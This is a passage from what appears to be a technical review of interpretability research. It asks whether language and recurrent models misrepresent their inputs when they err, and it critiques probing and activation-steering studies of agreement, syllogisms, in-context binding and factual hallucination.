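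Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, report many edits that fail this kind of test. They studied mainly Mamba models, which carry information from one token to the next in a memory called a recurrent state. Some questions require the model to work out an unstated concept and then answer with a fact about it. If the concept is Einstein and the question asks for his first name, replacing Einstein with Newton should change the answer to "Isaac". But one of their editing methods often made the models output the new concept itself, "Newton".

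The difference was large in Mamba-3. When the model only had to name the new concept, editing the residual stream and the recurrent state together put the concept among the model's five most likely next words in 677 of 728 trials. When the model had to use the concept to answer a question, the same method produced the right answer in none of 90 trials, and editing the recurrent state alone succeeded in 16 of the 90. These questions were already hard for the model, which answered only 27 of them correctly before any edit. But an experimenter who tested only naming would have concluded that the edits worked almost perfectly.

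The BERT experiment has a milder version of this problem. In English, a singular subject takes a singular verb, so the subject's number and the correct verb form always have the same label. An edit meant to change the subject's number at the final layer may therefore only change the choice of verb. Editing an earlier layer, or checking a second consequence of the subject's number, such as a later "itself" or "themselves", would be a better test.

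### Causing an error and finding one

In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version of the misrepresentation criterion, the experimenter creates a false state by patching in information from another input. This shows that a state of this kind could be wrong, which is all Harding's third criterion requires, but it doesn't show that the network ever produces a false state by itself.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues made the best-known edits of this kind to Othello-GPT in 2022. They used gradient descent to adjust the model's activations until their probes classified a disc on one square as the opposite colour. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. The edited state was false because the list of earlier moves had not changed. The experiment is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board, but the experimenters created the error. To explain an illegal move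 that Othello-GPT predicts without intervention, one would have to check whether the probes give the wrong state for a relevant square in that game, and whether correcting the representation of that square removes the illegal move.

The same is true of an older result that Li and colleagues cite in their paper on world models. A network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had a single neuron whose value tracked whether a review was positive. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed the neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. Fixing it at 0 halfway through a positive review would make the neuron's value wrong about that review, but this would not explain why the network sometimes misjudges reviews without intervention.

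In Canby and colleagues' experiments, BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep reduced this almost to zero at most settings. The edit therefore gave the experimenters nearly complete control over the verb, but it doesn't explain BERT's original errors on the other 1.4% of sentences. In those sentences, BERT might have misrepresented the subject's number, or represented it correctly but relied on the nearer noun to choose the verb.

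### A hard case: validity and plausibility

Language models, like people, tend to accept a bad argument when its conclusion is plausible. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi studied this in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), using 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises are false. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false.

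When Qwen2.5-32B answered without reasoning step by step, its accuracy depended heavily on whether the conclusion was plausible:

| Argument | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid | 68% | 98% |

When the model answers "valid" for an invalid argument with a plausible conclusion, it could be misrepresenting the argument as valid. Or it could be correctly representing the conclusion as plausible, with later layers wrongly using that plausibility to produce the answer.

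Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the activations just before the answer. They computed a validity direction by subtracting the average vector for arguments the model labelled invalid from the average for those it labelled valid. They computed a plausibility direction in the same way from statements the model labelled true or false. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In some of the later layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility direction reversed most of the model's answers about validity. Across models and prompts, the bias also tended to be stronger when the two directions were more similar.

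The experiment establishes a causal connection, but it fits both diagnoses, partly because the directions came from the model's own verdicts rather than the true labels. Bertolazzi and colleagues used the verdicts because they wanted to study what the model treats as valid. But this means that the activations should read "valid" whenever the model is about to answer "valid", even when that answer is wrong. As with the arithmetic probes in the previous section, a false reading so close to the output may only encode the answer the model is about to give.

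The control condition also fails. If the cosine between the plausibility and validity directions is 0.6, adding the plausibility vector moves the activations along the validity direction by 60% of that vector's length. The model's verdict might then change because later layers misuse plausibility, or because the edit directly raised the validity reading. An experimenter could remove the part of the plausibility vector that lies along the validity direction and check whether the rest still changes the verdict.

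A better test of the two diagnoses would use a probe trained on true validity at an earlier layer. If the probe classified the arguments that the model wrongly accepts as invalid, the model would have represented validity correctly but failed to use it. If it classified them as valid, misrepresentation would be more likely. Both diagnoses could also be right at different layers. An early vector might correctly represent the conclusion as plausible, and a middle layer might turn this into a false representation of validity that later layers use.

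The overlap between the directions can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-32B was more accurate on arguments whose validity matched their plausibility than on arguments where the two conflicted, and this gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 10 when the model reasoned step by step. Yet across the models, the directions were about as similar with step-by-step reasoning as without it.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activations on the plausibility task from those on the validity task and added 1.5 times the difference to every input. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the gap from 35 points to 7, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. If they averaged the four groups of arguments the same way before and after, these figures imply that accuracy rose from 64% to about 79% where validity and plausibility conflicted and fell from 99%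 to about 86% where they matched. The edit therefore caused nearly as many errors as it fixed.

An edit that corrected false states would move wrongly rejected arguments towards "valid" and wrongly accepted ones towards "invalid", but this edit added the same vector to both. The result for Qwen3-14B looks much better, with accuracy rising from 86.5% to 96.7%. However, 96.7% is also the accuracy listed for that model when it reasons step by step without any edit, so the figure may be a copying error.

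### When false information improves the answer

An edit that reliably fixes a model's answers can still make its representation of the input less accurate. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed vision-language models a grid of cards, each listing facts about an item, such as its cost, weight, colour and compatible items. The model had to choose a set of items that met several requirements. When asked about the items individually, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported every fact on an eight-card grid correctly in 90.5% of cases, but it chose a valid set in only 5.75%.

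To study such failures, Dai and colleagues altered one card that was not part of the solution. They made its item look attractive by giving it a low cost and the required colour, but left it incompatible with the others, so the right answer stayed the same. They kept 99 four-card problems that Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved in the original version and got wrong in the altered one. They then ran the model on each altered version, replacing its activations at every prompt position with those from its run on the original.

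| Layer of the replacement | Valid answers with activations from the original version | Valid answers with activations from an unrelated problem |
|---|---|---|
| Block 0 (the first) | 96% | 0% |
| Block 24 | 88% | 0% |
| Block 27 | 3% | 2% |

The unrelated problems rule out the possibility that activations from any problem the model can solve would help. But the success at block 0 is unsurprising, because replacing the activations at every position that early is almost the same as showing the model the original cards, and Dai and colleagues had selected problems that the model solved with those cards.

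The replacement brought in the original card's cost and colour, which were false of the altered card, so it also did not correct the model's representation of that card. The answers improved because this false information made the tempting item less tempting. The edit fixed up to 96% of the errors, but by Harding's definition it was not a correct intervention on cost and colour.

The sharp drop between blocks 24 and 27 does not show where the original error arose either. The experiment replaced activations only in the prompt, and the model writes its answer at later positions. By block 27, those positions may already have received the information used for the answer from unaltered activations in lower layers. Dai and colleagues do not claim that the model had already represented a complete solution, or that any one layer caused the failures. To test whether the model had misrepresented the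 tempting item as compatible, an experimenter would need to correct only that misrepresentation and leave the altered card's true cost and colour in place.

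## Two experiments that combine probing and intervention

Probing can suggest why a model made an error, and editing the model's activations can test that explanation. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) applied both methods to an early language model that sometimes gave a verb the wrong number. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) applied them to transformers that mixed up the items on a list. Editing improved accuracy in both studies, but the errors probably had different causes.

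### Subject-verb agreement in a recurrent network

Like the BERT experiment in the previous section, the 2018 study tested number agreement between subject and verb. Errors are more likely when a noun of the opposite number, called an attractor, stands between the two, as in "the boy near the cars greets". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will choose "greet".

The model came from Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, who trained it to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of recurrent network that was common before transformers. It reads one word at a time and cannot look back, so anything it needs to remember about the subject has to be in the state it carries forward. Much of that state consists of memory cells, 650 in each of two layers. At word t, a cell's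 value becomes

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

Here cₜ₋₁ is the old value and gₜ is a candidate for the new one. The gates fₜ and iₜ are values between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each word. A cell can carry the subject's number past an attractor if fₜ stays near 1 and iₜ stays near 0 until the verb.

Giulianelli and colleagues ran the network on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, and trained probes to predict the main verb's number from the activations at each word. They did not select these sentences by whether the network got them right. They then tested the probes on two groups of 50 to 100 new sentences each, one where the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one and one where it did not. The probe on the upper layer's memory cells was right 91% of the time on the correctly processed sentences and 65% on the others. In the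 lower layer the figures were 76% and 58%.

These averages cover every word, including the verb. Once the network has read "greets", its state shows that the verb is singular, whatever it had predicted. The 65% figure therefore mixes readings from before and after the network's prediction.

To track grammatical number through the sentence, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe at each word position and tested it at all the others. The subject was at position 0, an attractor at position 3 and the verb at position 6. When the network later chose the correct verb, probe accuracy dipped only slightly at the attractor. When it chose the wrong one, accuracy was already lower at positions 0 and 1, before the attractor, and fell below chance at positions 4 and 5. The network predicts the verb from its state at position 5.

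### Below chance is not the same as no information

Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that on the failed sentences the states "contain no information anymore" after the attractor. But with two equally common labels, a probe that finds no information should be right about half the time. As in the task with 1,000 words, readings that are wrong much more often than that still carry information. Below-chance accuracy suggests that the states tend to represent the wrong number, here the attractor's, rather than no number at all.

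A change of format could also push accuracy below chance. King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014), in *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, applied the same method to recordings of brain activity and noted that a classifier trained at one moment can score below chance at another because the informative pattern has flipped sign in between. This is unlikely to have happened in the LSTM. On correctly processed sentences, probes trained at any position from 1 to 5 worked about equally well at all of those positions, so the format seems to have been stable there.

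An unbalanced test set could push a probe's accuracy slightly below 50%. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same network made errors on 13% of sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor, but on 8% of those with a plural subject and a singular attractor. Suppose 60% of the failed sentences have singular subjects, and an uninformative probe answers "plural" 70% of the time. It will be right on 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46% of them. An accuracy of 46% would therefore be poor evidence of a false label, whereas 20% would be much better evidence.

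Selecting error trials weakens the conclusion further, because even if the network was only guessing, its guess was wrong on every one of these trials. Its choice of verb depends directly on the upper layer's state at position 5, so a probe that picked up this choice would score below chance even if the network had lost track of the subject. The reading at position 5 is therefore good evidence that the state favoured the wrong verb, but it adds little to what the output already showed. The reading at position 4 is slightly more informative because it comes a word earlier.

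The correctly processed sentences had an attractor in the same place, but the probes mostly read them correctly, so an attractor does not always reverse the reading. The reversal is correlated with the error, which we would expect whether the network was in a false state or guessing.

### Two records of number in one state

Lakretz and colleagues tested individual memory cells by fixing one unit's activation at zero at a time, using constructed sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy". Only two units had a large effect on the difficult sentences. Without unit 988, accuracy on singular subjects with plural attractors fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Without unit 776, accuracy on plural subjects with singular attractors fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Both units store the subject's number and keep their input gates nearly closed while the network reads the attractor.

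The rest of the network behaves differently. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from all the other units just after the subject, then tested it on later words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its score fell to about zero at the attractor, which means it was almost perfectly wrong, even though nobody had selected the sentences for errors. These units encode the number of the latest noun. After "cars" they encode a plural, which is correct about "cars" and looks false only if one expects them to represent the subject.

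Lakretz and colleagues also noticed, without measuring it systematically, that the two long-range units almost always encoded the subject's number correctly, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the units tracking the latest noun may have interfered. If so, the state on a failed sentence still contained the subject's number in two of 650 cells, and the attractor's number in many others. A probe on the whole layer has to combine these signals, as the output layer does, and both can get the subject's number wrong.

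Whether this counts as misrepresentation depends on which activations we take as h(s). If h(s) is the whole upper layer, the output layer uses it as a representation of a plural subject when the subject is singular, which fits Harding's definition. If h(s) is the pair of long-range cells, the representation is correct and the error comes from how the output layer weighs it against the other activations. Either way, the network retains some information about the subject.

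### Correcting the state at the subject

Giulianelli and colleagues also tried to prevent the errors. They let the network read a sentence as far as the subject, then used probes to predict the verb's number from the hidden activations and memory cells of both layers. They adjusted these activations along the gradient that moved the prediction closer to the true number, then let the network read the rest of the sentence.

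They tested the edit on sentences from Gulordava and colleagues, who had taken 41 English sentences from a corpus and made nine nonsense variants of each by replacing the content words. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The variants prevent the network from relying on which words usually occur together.

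| Sentences | Accuracy without the edit | Accuracy with the edit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 originals | 78.1% | 85.4% | 3 sentences |
| 369 nonsense variants | 70.7% | 75.6% | 18 sentences |

The net gains in the last column, calculated from the percentages, are small. The 18 variants are not independent evidence, because they all share the structures of the same 41 originals.

One of the sentences begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". Before the edit, the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher log-probability than "suggests" (−5.70 versus −5.75). Afterwards the values were −6.44 and −5.69, so the edit mainly made the wrong form less likely. The scores of "in" and "2003" barely changed. Across the test sentences, the probes' accuracy also stayed higher at later words, and it rose even for the gates, which the edit had not changed directly, so the network evidently carried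 the change forward and used it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, also treats the gain as evidence that the network's encoding of number affects its output.

The evidence for misrepresentation is weaker, because gradient edits can change other properties too. Giulianelli and colleagues checked that the edit caused no strong anomalies in the network's predictions on a small corpus, which rules out severe damage. But they did not compare the edit with a random one of the same size.

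Another difficulty is that the edit was made at the subject, one of the two places where the probes were most accurate, even on failed sentences. In some of the repaired sentences, the network may have represented the subject's number correctly but weakly, and the edit strengthened that representation enough to persist past the attractor. In others, the network may have represented the wrong number, and the edit reversed it. The overall accuracy figures do not separate these cases.

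In a few cases the edit may have supplied information that was not in the words. Gulordava and colleagues suspect that ambiguous sentences explain much of the network's poor accuracy on one of the two constructions in the test. Their example is "if you have any questions or need", where "needs" would also be acceptable, as a plural noun. A network that assigns "needs" a higher probability may therefore still have the subject's number right. An edit that favours "need" adds information about which of the two acceptable continuations the test counts as correct.

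The agreement study therefore gives good evidence that the network uses information about number, and moderate evidence that, when it makes an error, its overall state favours the wrong number after the attractor. It gives only weak evidence that a false state at the subject caused the errors. The least likely explanation is that the network had no representation of the subject's number, since the long-range cells usually seem to have kept the right number.

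### Recalling which task goes with which name

The 2026 experiments avoid some of these problems by giving the model many possible answers instead of two. In Ravulapalli and colleagues' task, the prompt pairs names of people or things with actions, and the model has to recall one of the pairs. In an invented example, the prompt lists "pilot: paint", "nurse: sing" and "judge: dig", followed by some filler and then "The task for nurse is:", and the right answer is "sing". Researchers call this in-context binding because the model has to link each name to its action using only the prompt.

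The main experiment used eight pairs and 64 random tokens of filler. Ravulapalli and colleagues drew new pairs for every trial, so neither the model nor a probe could do well by learning, for example, that nurses usually sing. They counted the highest-scoring of 25 possible actions as the model's answer. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time, but a model that could identify the eight listed actions and not match them to names would be right 12.5% of the time. With K pairs, this second baseline is 1/K.

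They tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. For each, they trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token of the question, chose the best layer using a second set of trials, and measured accuracy on a third. Two models made too few errors to analyse. Across the other 14, the probes predicted the right action on error trials 19.6 percentage points more often than the 1/K baseline, with a 95% interval from 10.1 to 29.6 points. The probe was right on 64% of the errors for Pythia-1.4B, but did worse than the baseline for the smallest Pythia model.

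Selecting cases where the model was wrong cannot explain an accuracy like 64%. Ruling out the model's wrong answer still leaves seven actions, and guessing among them would be right about 14% of the time.

The probe could still have been using a shortcut, such as picking the most recent action on the list. To test this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each of its eight names in turn. If the probe's answer didn't depend on the name, it would be the same every time and right once in eight. On Pythia-1.4B the probe was right 71% of the time. The model answered 26% of ordinary trials correctly. If it did about as well on these questions, the probe must have been right on at least 61% of the ones the model got wrong. This is good evidence that the activations linked the name in the question to its action, even in many cases where the model answered incorrectly.

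### Why a correct reading does not show that the output lost the information

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use a small counterexample to show that the model did not necessarily have the right answer in its activations and lose it on the way to the output.

Let Z be the right answer, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let R be the final state of the network and S the pair of scores it gives to the answers 0 and 1. The model chooses the answer with the higher score. Suppose that R = Z and S = (0, Z − 2):

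| Right answer Z | State R | Scores S | Model's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, −2) | 0 | Right |
| 1 | 1 | (0, −1) | 0 | Wrong |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever the right answer is 1. A probe that reads R gets the right answer on every one of these errors. But the second score is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so anyone who knew this rule could recover the right answer from the scores as easily as from the state.

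In general, the data-processing inequality gives

H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|Ẑ)

where Ẑ is the model's choice. In the example the three quantities are 0, 0 and 1 bit. All the loss occurs when the model picks the highest score. Adding 1.5 to the second score would make every answer right, which is the kind of repair that moving the threshold achieved on the logic questions described earlier.

Comparing a probe with the model's answers measures the gap between the two ends of this chain. Finding out whether the scores had lost information requires comparing a decoder of the state with a decoder of the scores on the same trials. Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison in Pythia-1.4B, using six pairs. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the two decoders had almost the same loss. The score decoder was right 18.1% of the time and the state decoder 14.0%.

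The comparison provides no evidence that the scores had lost information, but it was not a sensitive test. With six pairs, the 1/K baseline is 16.7%, so neither decoder did much better than guessing among the listed actions. Ravulapalli and Chadha had only 20 training examples per action, and they worded the test prompts differently from the training prompts. They also compared the scores with the network's last state, although probes on this model work best at an earlier layer. Information could become harder to use between that layer and the last one, and this comparison would not detect it.

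### Steering at different stages of training

The developers of Pythia published copies of the model from many points in its training, which allowed Ravulapalli and Chadha to repeat an intervention as the model developed. The edit adds a vector to the residual stream at the last token of the question:

a(h) = h + 0.5‖h‖u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector and u is a vector of length 1 that points from the action the model chose towards a target action. The target is either the true answer or the probe's answer. As a control, the experimenters also used a random direction of the same length. They applied the edits to Pythia-1.4B's errors in 400 trials with six pairs, and counted how many became right:

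| Training step | Errors | Repaired by steering to the true answer | Repaired by steering to the probe's answer | Repaired by a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, steering to the true answer repaired 80% of the errors. The edit could have corrected a misrepresented answer or installed one that the activations lacked, and the results fit the second explanation better. The repairs might still look like strong evidence of misrepresentation under the literal wording of Harding's test.

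When the probe's answer is correct, steering toward it is the same edit as steering toward the true answer. The two edits must therefore have repaired the same errors among those the probe read correctly, of which there were at most 56. So at least 183 of the 239 repairs were on trials where the probe's answer was wrong. On those trials, the experimenters, who knew the right answer, wrote it into the vector, and the later layers used it.

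In a separate set of 400 trials at step 8,000, the model made 321 errors, and the probe gave the correct answer on 74 of them (23%). Ruling out the model's wrong answer and guessing among the other five would be right about 20% of the time, so the probe had hardly any usable information about the correct answer on these errors.

The early model therefore resembles the invented network in the previous section where the edit installed missing information. At step 1,000, even inserting the true answer repaired only 9 errors. By step 8,000, the later layers could use an answer at the edited position, but the model seldom put the right answer there itself. Most of these repairs are better explained by the edit installing missing information, but this is not certain. A more powerful probe might have found the answer, and the list is still in the prompt, so other positions in the network may have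 held the right pairs.

Between step 8,000 and step 143,000, the share of errors repaired by steering to the probe's answer rose from 19% to 64%. Ravulapalli and Chadha say they cannot tell why from the totals they saved. The probe may have found the right target more often, or the model may have become more responsive to the edit. To distinguish these, they would need to know, for each error, whether the probe's target was right and whether the edit worked. They also chose the layer separately at each stage, so the edits were not always at the same layer.

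In Pythia-1.4B, steering to the true answer worked at step 8,000, which at least shows that the edit could be effective that early. The results for the larger Pythia-6.9B are harder to interpret because both kinds of steering became much more effective as training went on. Steering to the true answer repaired 98 of 214 errors at step 8,000 and 159 of 182 at step 143,000, while steering to the probe's answer repaired 35 and then 100.

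### Errors with the right answer in the activations

In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, by contrast, the vector already carried the true answer on most errors in a form that a linear probe could read. In the separate set of trials, the probe was right on 225 of 272 errors, or 83%. Steering to the probe's answer repaired 174 errors. The edit can't have installed the true answer from outside, because it depends only on the activations, the model's own choice and a probe trained on other trials. Steering in a random direction repaired only 21 errors, so disturbing the activations isn't enough to explain the 174 repairs.

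Misrepresentation is also a poor fit for most of these errors, even though Harding's test comes out positive, because the edit mostly strengthens a reading that was already correct. More likely, the later layers give the correct reading too little weight. The evidence for this is fairly strong, but it comes from one model on one artificial task. The probe was wrong on 47 of the 272 errors, and some of those may be real misrepresentations.

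The cause of the downstream failure is still unknown. On 78 of the 225 errors that the probe read correctly, the model gave the right action a probability of at least 1/6 but gave another action a higher one. On the other 147, the right action's probability was below 1/6. Ravulapalli and colleagues measured how strongly the output responds to small changes along the direction that carries the answer, and found that the response was no weaker on errors than on successes. The later layers are evidently sensitive to the information even when the model chooses the wrong action.

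The diagnosis does not apply to every model. In the earlier study, steering to the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average, but the gain in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B was only 4 points. Even steering to the true answer corrected 18% of that model's errors. When an edit towards the true answer has so little effect, the edited vector may have little influence on the model's answer, and the edit's failure is almost no evidence about whether the model represented the pair correctly elsewhere.

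## Factual errors: wrong knowledge or missing knowledge

Unlike the prompt in the list-recall task, a question such as "What is the national animal of Greenland?" does not contain its answer, so a model that cannot look anything up has to rely on its weights. If it answers wrongly, the weights may contain a false answer, the correct answer, or nothing relevant.

### Why truth is harder to probe than part of speech

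As with parts of speech, even an untrained network's activations for "The city of Surat is located in India" almost certainly carry full information, in the strict sense, about whether the sentence is true. The useful question is whether a decoder can classify it as true without a complete list of true sentences. If a probe trained on statements about some cities also succeeds on statements about others, the network's weights must have contributed, because the training labels can't have provided the new cities' locations.

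Like the truth probes discussed earlier, the probe may still succeed by tracking something that only correlates with truth, such as what people commonly say or what the model is about to answer. A probe that tracked the model's answer would label every false answer as true, and a researcher who trusted it would conclude each time that the model had stored a falsehood.

### Three failures behind a false answer

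| What the weights contain | How the error arises | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A falsehood | The model retrieves it | The same wrong answer under many phrasings, even when the prompt allows "I don't know" |
| The truth | The truth does not reach the output | The right answer under other phrasings, more often than luck would explain |
| Nothing relevant | The model guesses | Wrong answers that vary, or "I don't know" when the prompt allows it |

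A model can answer a question wrongly even when its weights contain the correct fact, because storing a fact in the weights doesn't guarantee that the activations represent it. If the question doesn't trigger retrieval of the fact, the activations may lack it in any usable form. The model can also retrieve the fact but not use it in later layers, in which case the activation vector is correct and the error occurs in those layers.

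A model can also store a fact only partially. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) divides factual errors into those about facts the model never stored and those about facts it stored too imprecisely to recall. An imprecise record might preserve that Greenland's national animal lives in the Arctic but not which animal it is. The answer "Arctic fox" would then be based partly on stored knowledge and partly on a guess.

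### Sorting errors by what the model can recall

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, sorted the errors of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by whether the model knew the right answer. They collected six answers to each trivia question. If all six were wrong, they attributed the error to ignorance. If all six were right, they treated the model as knowing the answer and asked again with a different prompt, counting any wrong answer as an error despite knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful answers. The models made such errors on 4–24% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. The rate was highest when the prompt included wrong answers to other questions.

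When an instruction to be factual was added, the model corrected 9–51% of the errors it had made despite knowing the answer, but at most about 3% of those it had made from ignorance. This difference comes partly from how the errors were sorted, because the first group contains only questions that the model answers correctly under another prompt. The activations also differed somewhat between the groups. Under the milder prompts, a linear classifier distinguished ignorance, errors despite knowledge and correct answers with about 50% accuracy, where chance was 33%.

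In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested the sorting by changing activations. They computed the average difference between activations for correct and wrong answers and added a multiple of it to 48 attention heads. This corrected 13–21% of errors despite knowledge and 5–7% of errors from ignorance. They argue that steering can only work if the model already has the answer. Other edits described earlier could add an answer, but this one is unlikely to, because one fixed vector can't contain the answers to 200 different test questions. It might instead disrupt wrong answers that were only slightly more probable than the right ones. Comparing it with random vectors would help to check this.

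Neither study isolates stored falsehoods. *HACK* uses "uninformed guess" for any confident error without knowledge, whether the model memorised a falsehood or made something up. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) excludes stored falsehoods by studying only confident errors on questions the model can answer correctly.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, come closer to separating them from guesses. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. A wrong answer counts as a "semantic illusion" if the model answers any version of the question correctly. If it never does, the wrong answer counts as a "confabulation", or goes into a third group if the model expresses uncertainty at least once.

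| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking only for an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With one that also allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

When the model was allowed to decline, most of the confabulations moved into the uncertain group, which suggests that many were guesses. A model that has stored a falsehood should usually still give it as an answer when allowed to decline, so the remaining 4% are the best candidates for stored falsehoods. However, a single expression of uncertainty was enough to remove a question from the confabulations, and a model can also guess confidently. Checking whether the wrong answer stayed the same across paraphrases would help separate stored falsehoods from guesses.

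The test for semantic illusions is lenient because one right answer is enough. If a model guessed independently among 20 plausible answers, it would have a 79% chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts. Real guesses are probably less varied than that, but some of the "accessible" knowledge may be luck. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma was right on 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%. Kim and colleagues also point out that trying more prompts can change a label from confabulation to illusion but never the reverse, so the labels partly depend on how many prompts researchers try.

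*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) likewise argues that a model may have a fact even if its first answer is wrong, because the right answer may be among its improbable outputs. Reinforcement learning can then make the right answer more likely by rewarding the model the rare times it produces it. To control for luck, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) compares giving the model the first token of the right answer with giving it the first token of a wrong answer of the same type that was equally probable beforehand.

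### How much is missing from the strongest models?

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the source passage up to where the answer appeared and asked it either to continue the passage or to answer a question. A fact counted as stored if most of the model's responses to either task were right. For a fact to count as known, the model had to pass four questions about it without seeing the passage. Two questions followed the source's order ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

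By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, they still failed on 11–12%. Most of the strongest models' errors on these facts would therefore be failures to recall facts they had stored.

The size of this gap depends on how storage and knowledge are defined. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test on any fact, independently of the other tests. It will pass at least one of two storage tests 99% of the time, but all four knowledge tests only 66% of the time. This resembles the reported pattern, although the model is equally reliable on every test.

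Better evidence comes from where the failures occur. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and recalled 63.3% of those it had stored. For the most visited pages, it had stored 99.5% and recalled 84.6% of those. Models also did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce an answer, but about as well or better when they could choose from a list. This suggests that they had stored the connection but had trouble retrieving it. With step-by-step reasoning, the models designed to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, and at most 20% of those they had not stored.

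The method does not identify stored falsehoods either. It counts a model as not having stored the fact whether the model completes the passage with the same wrong name eight times out of eight or gives eight different names. Some of the "empty shelves" in the title may therefore be facts that the model has stored incorrectly.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A truth probe gives a reading even for a statement about which there is no fact to store. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, a study they later revised, examined such statements in 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their method, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), covers the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. It uses four kinds of statement:

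| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| True | The city of Surat is located in India. |
| False | The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic. |
| Invented | The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates. |
| Fictional | The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. |

The last two kinds are neither true nor false of the real world. They differ in familiarity, since the models' training data probably included text about Bikini Bottom, the setting of a cartoon, but not about Norminsk.

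In one experiment, Dies and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all the others. They then retrained it with the invented statements labelled as true, and counted how many genuinely true statements it stopped classifying as true. They did the same with the fictional statements. In a second experiment, they placed 100 invented or fictional statements in the prompt and asked the model whether a true statement was true, false or neither. These are the percentages of true statements that changed from "true" to "not true":

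| Topic | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Words | 32.7% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Invented statements caused more reversals in every case. Dies and colleagues also found that activations for invented statements were closer to those for factual ones, while fictional statements formed a more distinct group. They conclude that a model's beliefs are less stable when the added content is unfamiliar.

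The probe experiment changed only the probe's training labels, not the model or its activations, so it does not show that any belief changed. It shows that a linear boundary has trouble putting invented statements on the same side as true ones without misclassifying some of the true ones. The number of statements of each type may also have affected the result. The word data contain 3,500 invented statements, 2,448 fictional ones and 2,469 true ones, so after the relabelling most of the "true" examples were invented. The other two topics also had more invented statements than fictional ones.

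The second experiment did change the models' answers. Without added statements, the models classified 61% of the true city statements as true, and adding the invented statements reversed about three-fifths of those answers. But fictional statements disrupted answers about medicines and words nearly as much, and the experiment did not test 100 ordinary true statements for comparison, so some of the effect may come from placing any long list before the question.

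### Is the reading of an invented statement false?

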